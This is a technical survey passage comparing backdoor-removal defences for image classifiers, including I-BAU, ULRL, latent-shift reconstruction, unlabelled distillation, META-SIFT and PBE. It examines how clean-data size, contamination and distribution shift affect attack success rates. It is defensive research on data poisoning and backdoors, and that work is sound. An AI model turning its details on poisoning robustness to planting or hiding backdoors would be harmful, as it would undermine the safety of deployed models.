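These results make I-BAU look slightly better than it would in practice. For each attack, Zeng and colleagues report I-BAU's results at the point where its accuracy had dropped about as much as the most effective rival's. A defender without the trigger can't tell which rival is most effective, so they can't know to stop at that point.

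The size of the clean set was varied only for the watermark backdoor. Three of the competing methods, Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR, reconstruct a trigger and train the network to ignore it. The other two are fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes the network guided by a teacher model. Before repair, the network had a clean accuracy (ACC) of 84.9% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.96%. Each table cell gives ACC / ASR in per cent.

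| Clean images | I-BAU | DeepInspect | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.6 / 3.4 | 82.9 / 7.2 | 81.8 / 6.0 | 82.6 / 49.3 | 81.6 / 99.9 | 56.8 / 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 82.2 / 7.0 | 80.6 / 10.1 | 78.4 / 6.5 | 80.2 / 33.4 | 81.4 / 99.6 | 46.8 / 7.1 |
| 500 | 80.1 / 5.2 | 80.2 / 1.1 | 78.2 / 25.7 | 77.0 / 21.9 | 78.1 / 85.7 | 38.5 / 9.1 |
| 100 | 76.9 / 4.0 | 69.5 / 1.1 | 84.1 / 99.9 | 83.5 / 99.7 | 73.0 / 97.8 | 36.1 / 5.8 |

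Zeng and colleagues count a repair as a failure if the attack success rate (ASR) stays at 20% or more, or if accuracy falls by more than ten points. They report that with 100 images, I-BAU passes, losing eight points of accuracy, and every other method fails. But TABOR, fine-pruning and NAD fail even with 5,000 images, so a shortage of data can't explain their failures. Only DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse pass with larger sets of images. DeepInspect removes the backdoor at every size and matches I-BAU with 500 images, but fails with 100 because it loses 15 points of accuracy.

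The table shows that I-BAU kept more accuracy than one other working defense when both had 100 images and were tested against one backdoor. The abstract suggests a much larger result.

### Re-tests with more attacks

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, tested I-BAU with 1% of the training data (500 images for CIFAR-10). They ran 12 attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, and ten on VGG-19. By Zeng and colleagues' own standard, I-BAU failed against all 12 attacks on PreAct-ResNet18 and seven of the ten on VGG-19.

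It failed in different ways against different attacks. On PreAct-ResNet18, it reduced the ASR of BadNets, Blended, SIG and SSBA (whose trigger differs from image to image) to about 10% or less, but accuracy fell by 13 to 19 points. Against the input-aware attack, accuracy fell by less than one point, but the ASR was still 70%. Against LF, which uses a smooth, low-frequency trigger, accuracy fell by 33 points and the ASR was still 88%, the worst result on both measures.

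Some of the I-BAU failures that Min and colleagues reported could come from poor tuning. They were promoting a rival method, and they ran I-BAU with BackdoorBench's code, whose settings may suit that benchmark's larger clean sets. But a defender who has 500 clean images and doesn't know the trigger would have the same difficulty tuning it, and Abad and colleagues also found that I-BAU badly reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

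Adversarial unlearning looks better with 2,500 images. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), a 2023 method from the same family, against six attacks on CIFAR-10. The average ASR fell to 1.1% and accuracy dropped by 3.8 points. SAU is a different algorithm from I-BAU, so this doesn't prove that I-BAU would do as well with the same data.

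### Overfitting when every weight can change

Unlike a mask, a weight update can build new connections, and a ResNet-18 has millions of weights to update. Adversarial unlearning can overfit in two ways. The network can memorize the clean images and lose features needed to classify other images. It can also learn to resist only the specific δ that the search found. If the search used too few images and found the wrong δ, this leaves the backdoor in place. Both seem to have happened in I-BAU's result on LF.

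The number of adjustable weights can't be the whole explanation. In Min and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning also fine-tuned the network on the same 500 images, and it lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on average but left an average ASR of 28%. Gentle fine-tuning changes the network little, so it preserves both accuracy and the backdoor. Wu and Wang saw the same with a low learning rate and 50 images. (Unless stated otherwise, the averages from Min and colleagues' tests, here and later, omit an attack called Blind. On the other datasets, it badly damaged PreAct-ResNet18 before any repair. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 2%, so almost any retraining raised it by dozens of points.)

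How much the network has to relearn from the clean set matters more. Feature shift tuning (FST), a fine-tuning method from 2023, starts by resetting the whole final layer to random values. Min and colleagues tested it on four datasets, using 1% of the training data as the clean set. On CIFAR-10, with 50 clean images per class, the network lost no accuracy on average. It lost 9 points on German traffic signs, with about nine images per class. With five per class, it lost 22 points on CIFAR-100 and 33 on Tiny ImageNet.

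Iwahana and colleagues also ran FST on Tiny ImageNet, but with 25 clean images per class. It lost about 9 points across five of their attacks. The attacks and settings differ, but the direction of the change is what we would expect from overfitting.

Making few updates limits the damage, and I-BAU usually needs only one round against a backdoor with a single target. Using one δ for all images also helps, since the network can't memorise a separate change for each image.

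Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the clean images, makes a small set more useful, but the alterations have to suit the task. NAD depends on augmentation. When Zeng and colleagues used NAD with 5,000 clean images of traffic signs, the model's accuracy ended below 50% on every single-trigger attack they tried. They blame NAD's random flipping, which is harmless for photographs of cats but changes the meaning of a sign.

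### Unlearning, then relearning

Min and colleagues' method, ULRL (short for "unlearn and relearn"), resets less of the network, only the neurons in the final layer that look suspicious. That layer has one neuron per class, so looking for suspicious neurons amounts to looking for suspicious classes.

1. ULRL trains the network to do badly on the clean images, until it gets fewer than 20% of them right.
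2. It compares each output neuron's weights before and after. If a neuron's changes differ from the typical change by more than a threshold, ULRL flags it. Then it restores the original weights.
3. It gives the flagged neurons random weights and fine-tunes the whole network for 20 passes through the clean set, minimising L + α Σ cos(w, w₀).

L is the ordinary loss on the clean images. The sum runs over the flagged neurons, where w₀ is a neuron's original weights and w is its new weights. The cosine is 1 when w and w₀ point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the penalty pushes the new weights away from the direction of the old ones.

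Min and colleagues reason that a backdoor gives a network an easy way to produce wrong answers, so training the network to answer wrongly strengthens the backdoor and makes it visible. On a Blended backdoor in CIFAR-10, the first two steps of their method, ULRL, flagged two of the ten output neurons, including the one for the target class. ULRL then reset only 1,026 parameters. The attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 28% within three passes and to 0.5% by the eighth, when accuracy was 90.4%.

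With 500 clean images and PreAct-ResNet18, ULRL brought the attack success rate below 3% for 11 of the 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. The clean-label attack stayed at 11.6% and needed 1,000 images. Across all four datasets, Min and colleagues report that ULRL raised this network's accuracy by three points on average. That gain comes entirely from the Blind attack, without which ULRL lost only 0.8 points.

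ULRL was less effective on VGG-19. With the same 500 images, it left an average ASR of 12.7% (including Blind), with SSBA at 37% and WaNet at 26%. ANP brought nine of the ten attacks below 9% on that network, but it left Blind at 99% and lost about two points more accuracy on average than ULRL.

Min and colleagues say that a higher learning rate removes several of the stubborn backdoors. They also chose the learning rate and α separately for different datasets and networks. A defender who can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) can't tell whether the learning rate was too low.

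They also varied the clean set from 50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. With 50 or 100 images, results were erratic, accuracy fell moderately, and ULRL did not adequately remove LF, WaNet, SSBA or the input-aware backdoor. They suspect that with so few images the unlearning step no longer identifies the right neurons. Results improved clearly at 250 images and were best between 500 and 1,000, so the "few clean samples" in the paper's title means several hundred. With 2,500 or more, results started to fluctuate again, so extra data don't always help if the other settings stay the same.

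### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the network

Iwahana and colleagues estimate a trigger's effect on the latent representation without searching for the trigger itself. The latent representation is the list of feature values that the final layer turns into class scores. The effect they estimate, called the trigger-activated change, is how much the trigger raises or lowers each value on average. A defender can't measure this change without triggered images.

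In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues proposed a substitute that needs only clean ones. For each class k, their method finds the smallest shift s that sends every clean image to that class when added to its features z:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(z + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image and every other class j

The vectors w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for the two classes. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it exactly. A backdoor makes its target class unusually easy to reach, so that class should have an unusually short shift. The method treats a class as the target if its shift is short enough, by a threshold measured in standard deviations. It then fine-tunes the network to label clean images correctly with and without the target's shift added to their features.

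The size of the clean set affects the shifts through the constraints. For each competing class j, only the most resistant image affects the solution. Removing images therefore either shortens the shifts or leaves them unchanged, and a shift that is too short may not reproduce the trigger's full effect.

The main experiments use 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 and about 1,960 for GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset. The table compares the method's results on ResNet-18 with those of three others, averaged over six attacks. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

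| Method | CIFAR-10: ACC / ASR (%) | GTSRB: ACC / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.7 / 99.7 | 94.2 / 99.0 |
| Latent reconstruction | 92.2 / 2.4 | 93.9 / 2.4 |
| SAU | 90.0 / 1.1 | 92.9 / 0.1 |
| FT-SAM | 92.9 / 2.0 | 94.6 / 34.1 |
| ANP | 89.9 / 49.3 | 84.2 / 59.4 |

On Tiny ImageNet, latent reconstruction lowered the ASR to 0.4% and accuracy from 62.2% to 58.9%. Its weakest result was an ASR of 10.9% against BadNets, the oldest attack, on CIFAR-10. Iwahana and colleagues say that on GTSRB their method scored substantially higher than its competitors on a combined measure of accuracy and removal, but in their table SAU scores slightly higher, at 98.6 against 98.0. ANP's figures are also odd, since it did better in three earlier re-tests with only 500 images than it did here. Its settings probably matter as much as its data.

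The threshold is a weak point because it leaves little margin and differs between datasets. On CIFAR-10, it was −2.0 standard deviations, while the BadNets target class scored −2.35 and the most extreme class in a healthy network scored −1.48. On Tiny ImageNet, Iwahana and colleagues used −3.5. A healthy network there reached −2.45, which would have been a false alarm at the CIFAR-10 threshold.

The defense can still work without identifying the target class. Using a randomly chosen class's shift at each step instead kept the average ASR below 5% on all three datasets. However, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell by another five points, and the input-aware backdoor on that dataset still had an ASR of 20%.

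The shifts can also be used to decide which neurons to prune. On CIFAR-10, pruning this way left an average attack success rate of 46% and an accuracy of 90.7%, both worse than fine-tuning with the same shifts. So with 2,500 images and a good estimate of what the backdoor does, fine-tuning can work better than pruning.

The method assumes a single target class, and Iwahana and colleagues leave multiple targets to future work. I-BAU doesn't make this assumption. With 5,000 images, it reduced the attack success rate to 10% for a backdoor that shifts every class to the next one, but accuracy fell by six points.

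### Whether there is a common minimum

Min and colleagues provide the best comparison across datasets because they gave every method 1% of the training data. The table shows the change in accuracy and the remaining attack success rate (ASR) on PreAct-ResNet18, excluding the Blind attack.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean images per class | I-BAU: change in ACC (points) / ASR (%) | ANP | ULRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
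| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | −11.5 / 47 | −5.3 / 6 | −0.1 / 1 |
| GTSRB | 43 | about 9 | −40.8 / 46 | −2.8 / 1 | −1.0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5 | −8.6 / 71 | −5.7 / 22 | −0.9 / 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 5 | −6.5 / 88 | −3.0 / 45 | −1.7 / 0 |

(ANP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 omits one attack, for which the published table has accuracy rising from 69% to an implausible 90%.)

No single number of clean images, per class or in total, fits these results. ANP worked well with nine images per class on traffic signs, where images of one class look alike, but poorly with five per class on Tiny ImageNet. ULRL removed the backdoors with five per class, but on VGG-19 it left several CIFAR-10 backdoors partly working even with 50 per class. I-BAU removed less on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although Tiny ImageNet's clean set had twice as many images.

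The number of clean images needed also depends on the attack. ULRL needed more data for the clean-label backdoor than for the others. I-BAU lost more accuracy when there were more target classes, dropping 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean images and seven triggers aimed at seven classes. The poisoning rate made less difference to I-BAU. Against the watermark backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it lost 3.2 points of accuracy and left an ASR of 13%.

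For a CIFAR-10 classifier with one target class, ULRL removed nearly all of a wide range of backdoors with 500 clean images, the fewest for any method that changes the weights, but it did so on only one of two networks. With 2,500 images, SAU, FT-SAM and latent reconstruction all succeeded on ResNet-18. With only 50 images, the evidence is better for AWM, although it lowers the classifier's accuracy.

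## Clean sets that are unlabelled, contaminated or unlike the training data

The results so far are for clean sets with correct labels, no triggered images and the same source as the training data. Missing labels are the mildest problem and lower accuracy by about one point. A handful of triggered images can undo a repair almost completely. With images from another source, most repairs still remove the backdoor but can lower accuracy by ten points or more.

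### Repair without labels

A backdoored network classifies clean images about as well as a healthy one, so its predictions can replace labels. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to repair networks by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher, here the suspect network. The student trains only on clean images, where the backdoor stays inactive, so it should learn the normal behaviour and not the backdoor.

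The student starts as a copy of the teacher with some weights randomly reset. Distillation would change nothing if the student were an exact copy, and would need far more images if all its weights were random. Pang and colleagues reset 1% of the weights in the earliest layers and 27% in the last two of the network's eight blocks, about a fifth of all weights. They had found that resetting early layers scattered the features of images from the same class, while resetting deep layers kept them together and weakened the link between the trigger and the target class.

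Both networks turn their class scores z into probabilities:

p[k] = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T controls how much weight the less likely classes get. Training then adjusts the student to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the teacher's and student's probabilities are. The formula does not use the true label.

Pang and colleagues tested six attacks, with 14 backdoored ResNet-18 networks for each. They compared distillation, which used unlabelled images, with six repairs that used the same number of labelled images. The table shows averages for three of these, all with 2,500 images.

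| Method | Labels | CIFAR-10: ACC / ASR (%) | GTSRB: ACC / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 92.7 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 97.5 |
| Distillation, 2,500 images | No | 91.6 / 3.7 | 97.1 / 0.5 |
| Distillation, 5,000 images | No | 92.1 / 4.9 | 98.2 / 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 92.0 / 21.3 | 99.8 / 54.9 |
| ANP | Yes | 90.1 / 1.6 | 95.8 / 16.3 |
| I-BAU | Yes | 91.2 / 10.5 | 99.8 / 5.3 |

With 2,500 images, distillation lost 1.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on GTSRB. The comparison of backdoor removal isn't quite fair to I-BAU, because Pang and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds instead of its usual five.

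In the GTSRB column, five of the six labelled repairs raised accuracy above 99%, because the 2,500 labelled images corrected some of the network's mistakes. A distilled student learns only from its teacher and mostly repeats those mistakes, so distillation's accuracy was 2.7 points lower than I-BAU's.

The layered reset matters less than its place in the method suggests. Spreading the same number of resets evenly over all layers gave almost the same result, 91.4% ACC and 3.9% ASR. Only the opposite schedule, with most resets in early layers, reduced accuracy substantially, to 86.3%.

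Pang and colleagues also trained the student with only the teacher's most likely class as the label for each image. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by another 1.1 points and left an ASR of 2.8%. The result suggests a defender could run ANP or I-BAU with the suspect network's predictions as labels and lose little, though Pang and colleagues didn't test this.

When the attacker used BadNets to poison 20% of the training set instead of 10%, the ASR after distillation rose from 3.0% to 19.3%. Pang and colleagues suspect that heavy poisoning biases the teacher towards the target class in general, and that the student copies this bias.

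This kind of distillation needs a teacher that outputs class scores. Many downloaded networks are backbones, which turn images into features for a classifier that the user adds later. *Rethinking the Necessity of Labels in Backdoor Removal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Contrastive Backdoor Defense to repair these backbones. It uses the contrastive loss, which is low when a network gives similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. The defender searches for input changes that raise this loss, then fine-tunes the backbone to resist them. Xiong and colleagues found that the changed images mimic triggered ones, so the method is a form of adversarial unlearning that needs no labels. They report that it works at least as well as repairs that use labels, on backbones from both supervised and self-supervised training.

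### What a few triggered images do

A repair trains the network to predict the label of each image in the clean set. If a poisoned image gets into the set, it contains the real trigger and has the attacker's label, so training on it teaches the network the association that the repair was meant to remove.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on two repairs. They planted a BadNets backdoor in a GTSRB classifier at a 5% poisoning rate and gave the defender 1,000 images. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 97.4%.

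| Repair | ASR with a clean set (%) | Poisoned images added per 1,000 | ASR with the contaminated set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 12.6 | 8 | 81.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 18.8 | 30 | 62.7 |

Eight poisoned images in a thousand were enough to bring most of the backdoor back. I-BAU was more sensitive to them than Neural Cleanse, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to I-BAU putting the artificial trigger on fewer images. That explanation is odd, because I-BAU's objective puts the trigger on every image. The experiments covered only one attack on one dataset, and did not include pruning methods such as ANP. ANP probably has the same weakness, because removing a backdoor neuron would raise the loss on any poisoned image in the set.

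A defender therefore cannot get a usable clean set by sampling at random from a poisoned training set. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a thousand random images include about 50 poisoned ones, six times the number that made I-BAU fail.

Inspecting images by hand can miss most of the poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. In each set, one of 16 attacks had altered 100 images. The inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed both image and label, but over 86% when it changed only the image, which is hardly better than guessing. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

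If inspectors with these error rates checked the thousand random images above, they would accept about 870, of which about five (0.6%) would be poisoned. I-BAU failed at 0.8% contamination. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, though, and people may do better with larger photographs.

Automated screening was no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues tried five methods that score each image by how unusual it is and keep the most ordinary ones. Many of the results were worse than random selection. The worst result came against Narcissus, a clean-label attack that had poisoned 10% of the target class. One method reconstructed a picture of each class from the poisoned network and kept the images closest to it. All 100 images it kept for the target class were poisoned. Presumably the network had learned the trigger as the class's most typical feature, so the reconstruction contained the trigger.

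### Picking clean images out of a poisoned training set

Some defenders have the training data but can't trust it, for example a company that trained its own model on images from the web. Most of those images are clean, and the company needs to find only a few hundred of them. It can throw away thousands of good images as long as all the ones it keeps are clean.

META-SIFT, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that a network trained only on clean images does badly on poisoned ones. The trigger means nothing to such a network, and the attacker's labels look wrong. META-SIFT therefore looks for the part B of the dataset that maximises

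Σ L(θ*(B), z) over all images z outside B

where θ*(B) stands for the weights of a network trained on B. B has to include the same number of images from each class and at least half of the dataset, on the assumption that more images are clean than poisoned.

Training a network for every possible B is infeasible, so META-SIFT uses a small second network to give each image a weight between 0 and 1, based on its loss. In a single pass through the data, the classifier trains on the weighted images while the small network adjusts the weights to raise the classifier's loss on the images left out. META-SIFT trains several such pairs, uses them to weight randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image, and averages the weights. The images with the highest average weights in each class become the clean set.

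For 12 kinds of poisoning on CIFAR-10, META-SIFT selected 1,000 images in under ten minutes, none of them poisoned. Its selections from three ten-class subsets of ImageNet were equally pure. Purity is harder to maintain in larger selections. On GTSRB, purity stayed high against Narcissus up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the training set, which is roughly what many repairs need.

The images META-SIFT selected also worked almost as well as clean ones, at least for detecting poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on 100 clean images caught 89.3% of BadNets images. It caught 88.5% when trained on 100 images selected by META-SIFT, and 44.9% when trained on 100 random images.

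Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, alternate between cleaning the network and cleaning the data. Their method relies on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In a network without a backdoor, the wrong answers spread evenly over the other classes. In their backdoored networks, at least 40% of the adversarial examples went to the target class, and the network's internal features for these examples resembled those for triggered images. So an adversarial example can stand in for a triggered image that the defender doesn't have.

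Their method, Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE), repeats four steps:

1. Take a random sample of the training set, poisoned images included.
2. Make adversarial examples from the sample and fine-tune the network on them, using the original images' labels.
3. Fine-tune on the unaltered sample to recover accuracy.
4. Run every training image through the original and the repaired network, and compare the two lists of class scores by cosine similarity. The images whose scores changed least form the sample for the next round.

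The last step works because a repair should change the network's predictions mainly on images with the trigger. PBE keeps only the top 10% or 20% of images at first, and up to 70% in later rounds. On a Blended backdoor, the average precision of the ranking (1 is perfect) rose from 0.25 to 0.93.

A defender who already has a clean set can run steps 2 and 3 once and stop, which allows a direct comparison. The table averages results over four attacks: BadNets, Blended, SIG and WaNet.

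| Dataset | No defence: ACC / ASR (%) | PBE with a 5% clean set | PBE without a clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6 / 99.6 | 94.0 / 1.0 | 93.6 / 3.8 |
| GTSRB | 99.0 / 98.6 | 94.9 / 1.1 | 90.4 / 8.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.8 / 99.8 | 62.2 / 3.1 | 59.1 / 6.6 |

(The averages leave out the input-aware attack. Its figures with and without a clean set are identical to two decimals on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so they can't be separate results.)

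On CIFAR-10, doing without a clean set makes little difference except against BadNets, where the ASR was 11.3% instead of 1.1%. Mu and colleagues explain that a few leftover BadNets images are enough to maintain the backdoor, which is consistent with the effect of eight such images on I-BAU. On GTSRB, accuracy fell by more than eight points. These results may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Mu and colleagues chose the size of the adversarial changes separately for each attack, which a real defender can't do.

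Several later methods build on this link between adversarial examples and backdoors. PBE needs the training set, but its successor in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) works with a different poisoned set and adds a filter to help clean it. *ABDP* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues) uses adversarial examples to identify the target class and then trains a clean model.

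*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports the most optimistic results, using CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text, to separate clean training images from poisoned ones. Fine-pruning and ANP could do better with the images it selected than with a clean set of 5%. The full defence still reduced the ASR to 0.7% with a version of CLIP that had only 7.5% accuracy. It also worked when CLIP itself had a backdoor.

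If other groups confirm this, a defender who has the poisoned training set may hardly need a separate clean set, but the result doesn't help someone who has downloaded only the model.

### Images from another source

Even a perfect filter has a drawback, because the network has already trained on the images it selects. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared such images with several kinds that the network had never seen. They fixed the clean set at 5% of the training set and varied only where the images came from:

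- Seen images are clean ones from the poisoned training set. Wei and colleagues selected them knowing exactly which images were poisoned, so they represent the best that filtering could do.
- Reserved images come from the same dataset, but the network did not train on them.
- Brightness-changed images have a change in lighting that did not occur in training.
- Synthetic images come from separate generative models, not from the suspect network.
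- External images are ImageNet photographs, selected and shrunk to match CIFAR-10.

The experiments used seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, LF, SSBA, SIG and the input-aware attack. The seven repairs were ANP, plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, FST, NAD, SAU and NPD, which filters the trigger's effect out of the network's features. Each experiment ran five times.

Images the network had seen in training preserved accuracy best with every repair method. They removed backdoors less reliably, and fine-tuning on them worked poorly against the Blended attack, for which unseen images worked better. Wei and colleagues suggest that unseen images push the weights further from their backdoored values. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning stalls on images a network already classifies correctly, since a network makes more errors on unseen images.

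Larger changes to the weights can also disrupt everything else the network has learned. Each cell of the table shows ACC / ASR in per cent for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18.

| Repair | Reserved | Brightness-changed | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.03 / 1.28 | 86.91 / 0.28 | 88.44 / 0.46 | 82.74 / 0.00 |
| NPD | 87.85 / 0.20 | 87.58 / 0.38 | 87.30 / 1.00 | 84.33 / 0.11 |
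| Fine-tuning | 88.72 / 1.90 | 88.23 / 1.57 | 86.19 / 3.23 | 76.42 / 1.67 |
| FT-SAM | 90.20 / 1.22 | 89.72 / 1.58 | 87.82 / 0.83 | 79.66 / 0.80 |
| FST | 86.53 / 0.23 | 86.31 / 0.53 | 85.04 / 0.29 | 77.55 / 0.29 |
| SAU | 86.79 / 0.68 | 87.58 / 1.73 | 88.50 / 0.42 | 79.87 / 0.78 |

Wei and colleagues write in their abstract that images from other sources "significantly degrade the defensive performance". The loss here is in accuracy, which is eight points lower on average with external images than with reserved ones. The repairs still remove the backdoor. The ASR never exceeds 3.3%, and for four of the six repairs it is lower with external images than with reserved ones.

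The size of the drop depends on how freely the repair can change the network. Fine-tuning lost 12.3 points and FT-SAM 10.5, while ANP lost 6.3 and NPD 3.5. In this table, NPD is the best choice for a defender with only external images, although FT-SAM is best with reserved images.

Milder shifts had little effect. Average accuracy was half a point lower with the brightness change than with reserved images, and one point lower with synthetic images. SAU did better with both than with reserved images. The claim that all three kinds of shifted data cause "significant" losses of accuracy is therefore too strong for this attack.

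BadNets is a fairly easy backdoor to remove, and Wei and colleagues warn that unfamiliar images can make the attack success rate (ASR) more variable. Blended still had an ASR of 10.1% after FT-SAM was applied with external images. We would need the corresponding figure for reserved images to tell whether the distribution shift was responsible.

Distillation without labels shows nearly the opposite pattern. Pang and colleagues used unlabelled images from three other sources to repair their CIFAR-10 networks, which had an average ACC of 92.7% before repair.

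| Images for distillation | Average ACC / ASR (%) | Highest ASR for one attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 91.6 / 3.7 | 9.9 (WaNet) |
| German traffic signs, 2,500 | 82.6 / 18.0 | 83.9 (WaNet) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 2,500 | 91.1 / 15.3 | 61.8 (Blended) |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes, 20,000 in total | 92.0 / 9.7 | 22.6 (WaNet) |

With the two ImageNet collections, the network maintained its accuracy but retained some of its backdoors. On the Blended network, Tiny ImageNet images lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and left the attack success rate at 62%.

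These results may differ from Wei and colleagues' because the networks were trained to match different things. Their repairs used labels, which train the network to do whatever best classifies the new images. A student that copies its teacher stays close to the teacher's behaviour, which protects accuracy, but if an unfamiliar image slightly activates the backdoor, the student learns that response too.

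Pang and colleagues give a similar explanation for Blended, SIG and WaNet, whose triggers change an image only slightly. They think some web images contain faint noise that resembles these triggers. In their tests, adding more images from the ImageNet collections raised the ASR for these three attacks. But with the total fixed at 2,000 images, the ASR tended to fall as the number of classes rose.

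### Adjusting the images to suit the network

Since external images cost accuracy by being unlike the training data, Wei and colleagues try to make them more alike before the repair begins. Their method, Guided Input Calibration (GIC), has no training images to compare with, so it uses the suspect network as a guide. It looks for a transformation g that solves

min over g of Σ ℓ(f(g(x)), y) subject to ‖g(x) − x‖ ≤ δ

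Here f is the suspect network, ℓ is the classification loss, and the sum is over the clean images x and their labels y. In the experiments, g adds a separate pattern to each image and adjusts it over 100 steps, changing no pixel value by more than 0.1. These patterns do the reverse of adversarial perturbations, since they raise the network's confidence in the correct label.

The adjustment risks adding the trigger to images of the target class, because that is the quickest way to make a backdoored network more certain of them. The limit δ is meant to prevent this and should rule out a solid checkerboard, but a faint pattern over the whole image, as in Blended, could still fit within it. Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images did not look like poisoned ones, even for attacks that change images only slightly.

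They also offer a theorem for two-class problems, in which φ(x) is the list of features that the network computes for an image and W is the final layer's weights. If an adjusted image g(x) and a training image x′ both receive probability p, then

‖φ(g(x)) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²) · (log((1 − p)/p))²

M is the largest possible norm of an image's features. The features of two images can never be more than 2M apart, so the first term alone is a valid bound for any pair of images. The full bound becomes informative only when the network is close to its maximum possible confidence. It also applies to every training image with the same confidence, and a backdoored network is very confident about poisoned images. The theorem therefore can't show that GIC moves images towards the clean part of the training set, and the case for GIC depends on the experiments.

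The results on CIFAR-10 are encouraging. With external images and BadNets, GIC raised accuracy from 76.4% to 85.1% after fine-tuning and from 82.7% to 86.5% after ANP. Across the six repairs, it recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost by using external images. It usually raised the ASR, but by less than one point each time. This is expected, because making the images more familiar to the network also makes them less effective at helping it forget the backdoor.

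GIC gained only half a point on average with reserved images, so it is of little use to a defender who has in-distribution data. It also doesn't help a defender without labels, because its objective contains the label y. The network's predictions could replace the labels, but the adjustment would then make the network more certain of its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

Wei and colleagues also tested FT-SAM with synthetic images on two other datasets:

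| Dataset | Attack | Without GIC: ACC / ASR (%) | With GIC: ACC / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | BadNets | 90.08 / 0.43 | 96.62 / 0.35 |
| GTSRB | Blended | 88.41 / 0.76 | 92.02 / 1.35 |
| GTSRB | Input-aware | 93.42 / 0.89 | 96.04 / 0.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 15.39 / 0.04 | 39.62 / 0.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blended | 18.56 / 0.16 | 43.06 / 0.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Input-aware | 22.02 / 1.95 | 45.02 / 1.57 |

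On GTSRB, GIC reduced a noticeable loss of accuracy to a small one. On Tiny ImageNet, it more than doubled accuracy, but accuracy was still low. The BadNets model reached 39.62% with GIC, whereas the ResNet-18 that Iwahana and colleagues used for this dataset had an accuracy of 62% before repair. The near-zero ASRs are of little value when a network misclassifies most clean images.

The number of images is probably not the main cause, because FST lost only about nine points in Iwahana and colleagues' tests with the same share of real images. Accurate synthetic images of 200 classes are harder to produce than those of ten, and a change of at most 0.1 per pixel can't add details that the generator left out.

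## Repair with synthetic images made from the model

A defender with no usable images still has the suspect model, which retains some information about its training data. Two kinds of method use the model to make repair data. Model inversion optimises artificial images until the model assigns them confidently to a chosen class, and an existing defence then uses them as its clean set. Data-free distillation trains an image generator against the model and uses the generated images to train a student network. On CIFAR-10, the best method of each kind cut the attack success rate of nearly every backdoor to below 10%, but one lost less than one percentage point of accuracy and the other more than ten. Both kinds of method can pass the backdoor on to the repaired network, because the backdoored model helps to make the images.

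### Why ordinary inversion makes poor repair data

For a class y, the simplest form of inversion looks for an image x that solves

min over x of L(f(x), y)

where f is the suspect model and L its classification loss. Nothing in this objective favours realistic images, and for colour photographs the result looks like noise. DeepInspect, one of the older trigger-reconstruction methods, made its images this way.

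Later methods use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image and a discriminator D that scores how real the image looks. The defender trains the GAN on public images and then searches for z instead of x:

min over z of L(f(G(z)), y) − D(G(z))

This version, called GMI, produces recognisable faces and traffic signs. Chen and colleagues found that synthetic images can look realistic and still repair a model much less well than clean images. They ran I-BAU on a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, using images from an improved generator that were almost indistinguishable from real ones. The average ASR afterwards was still more than ten times as high as with clean images.

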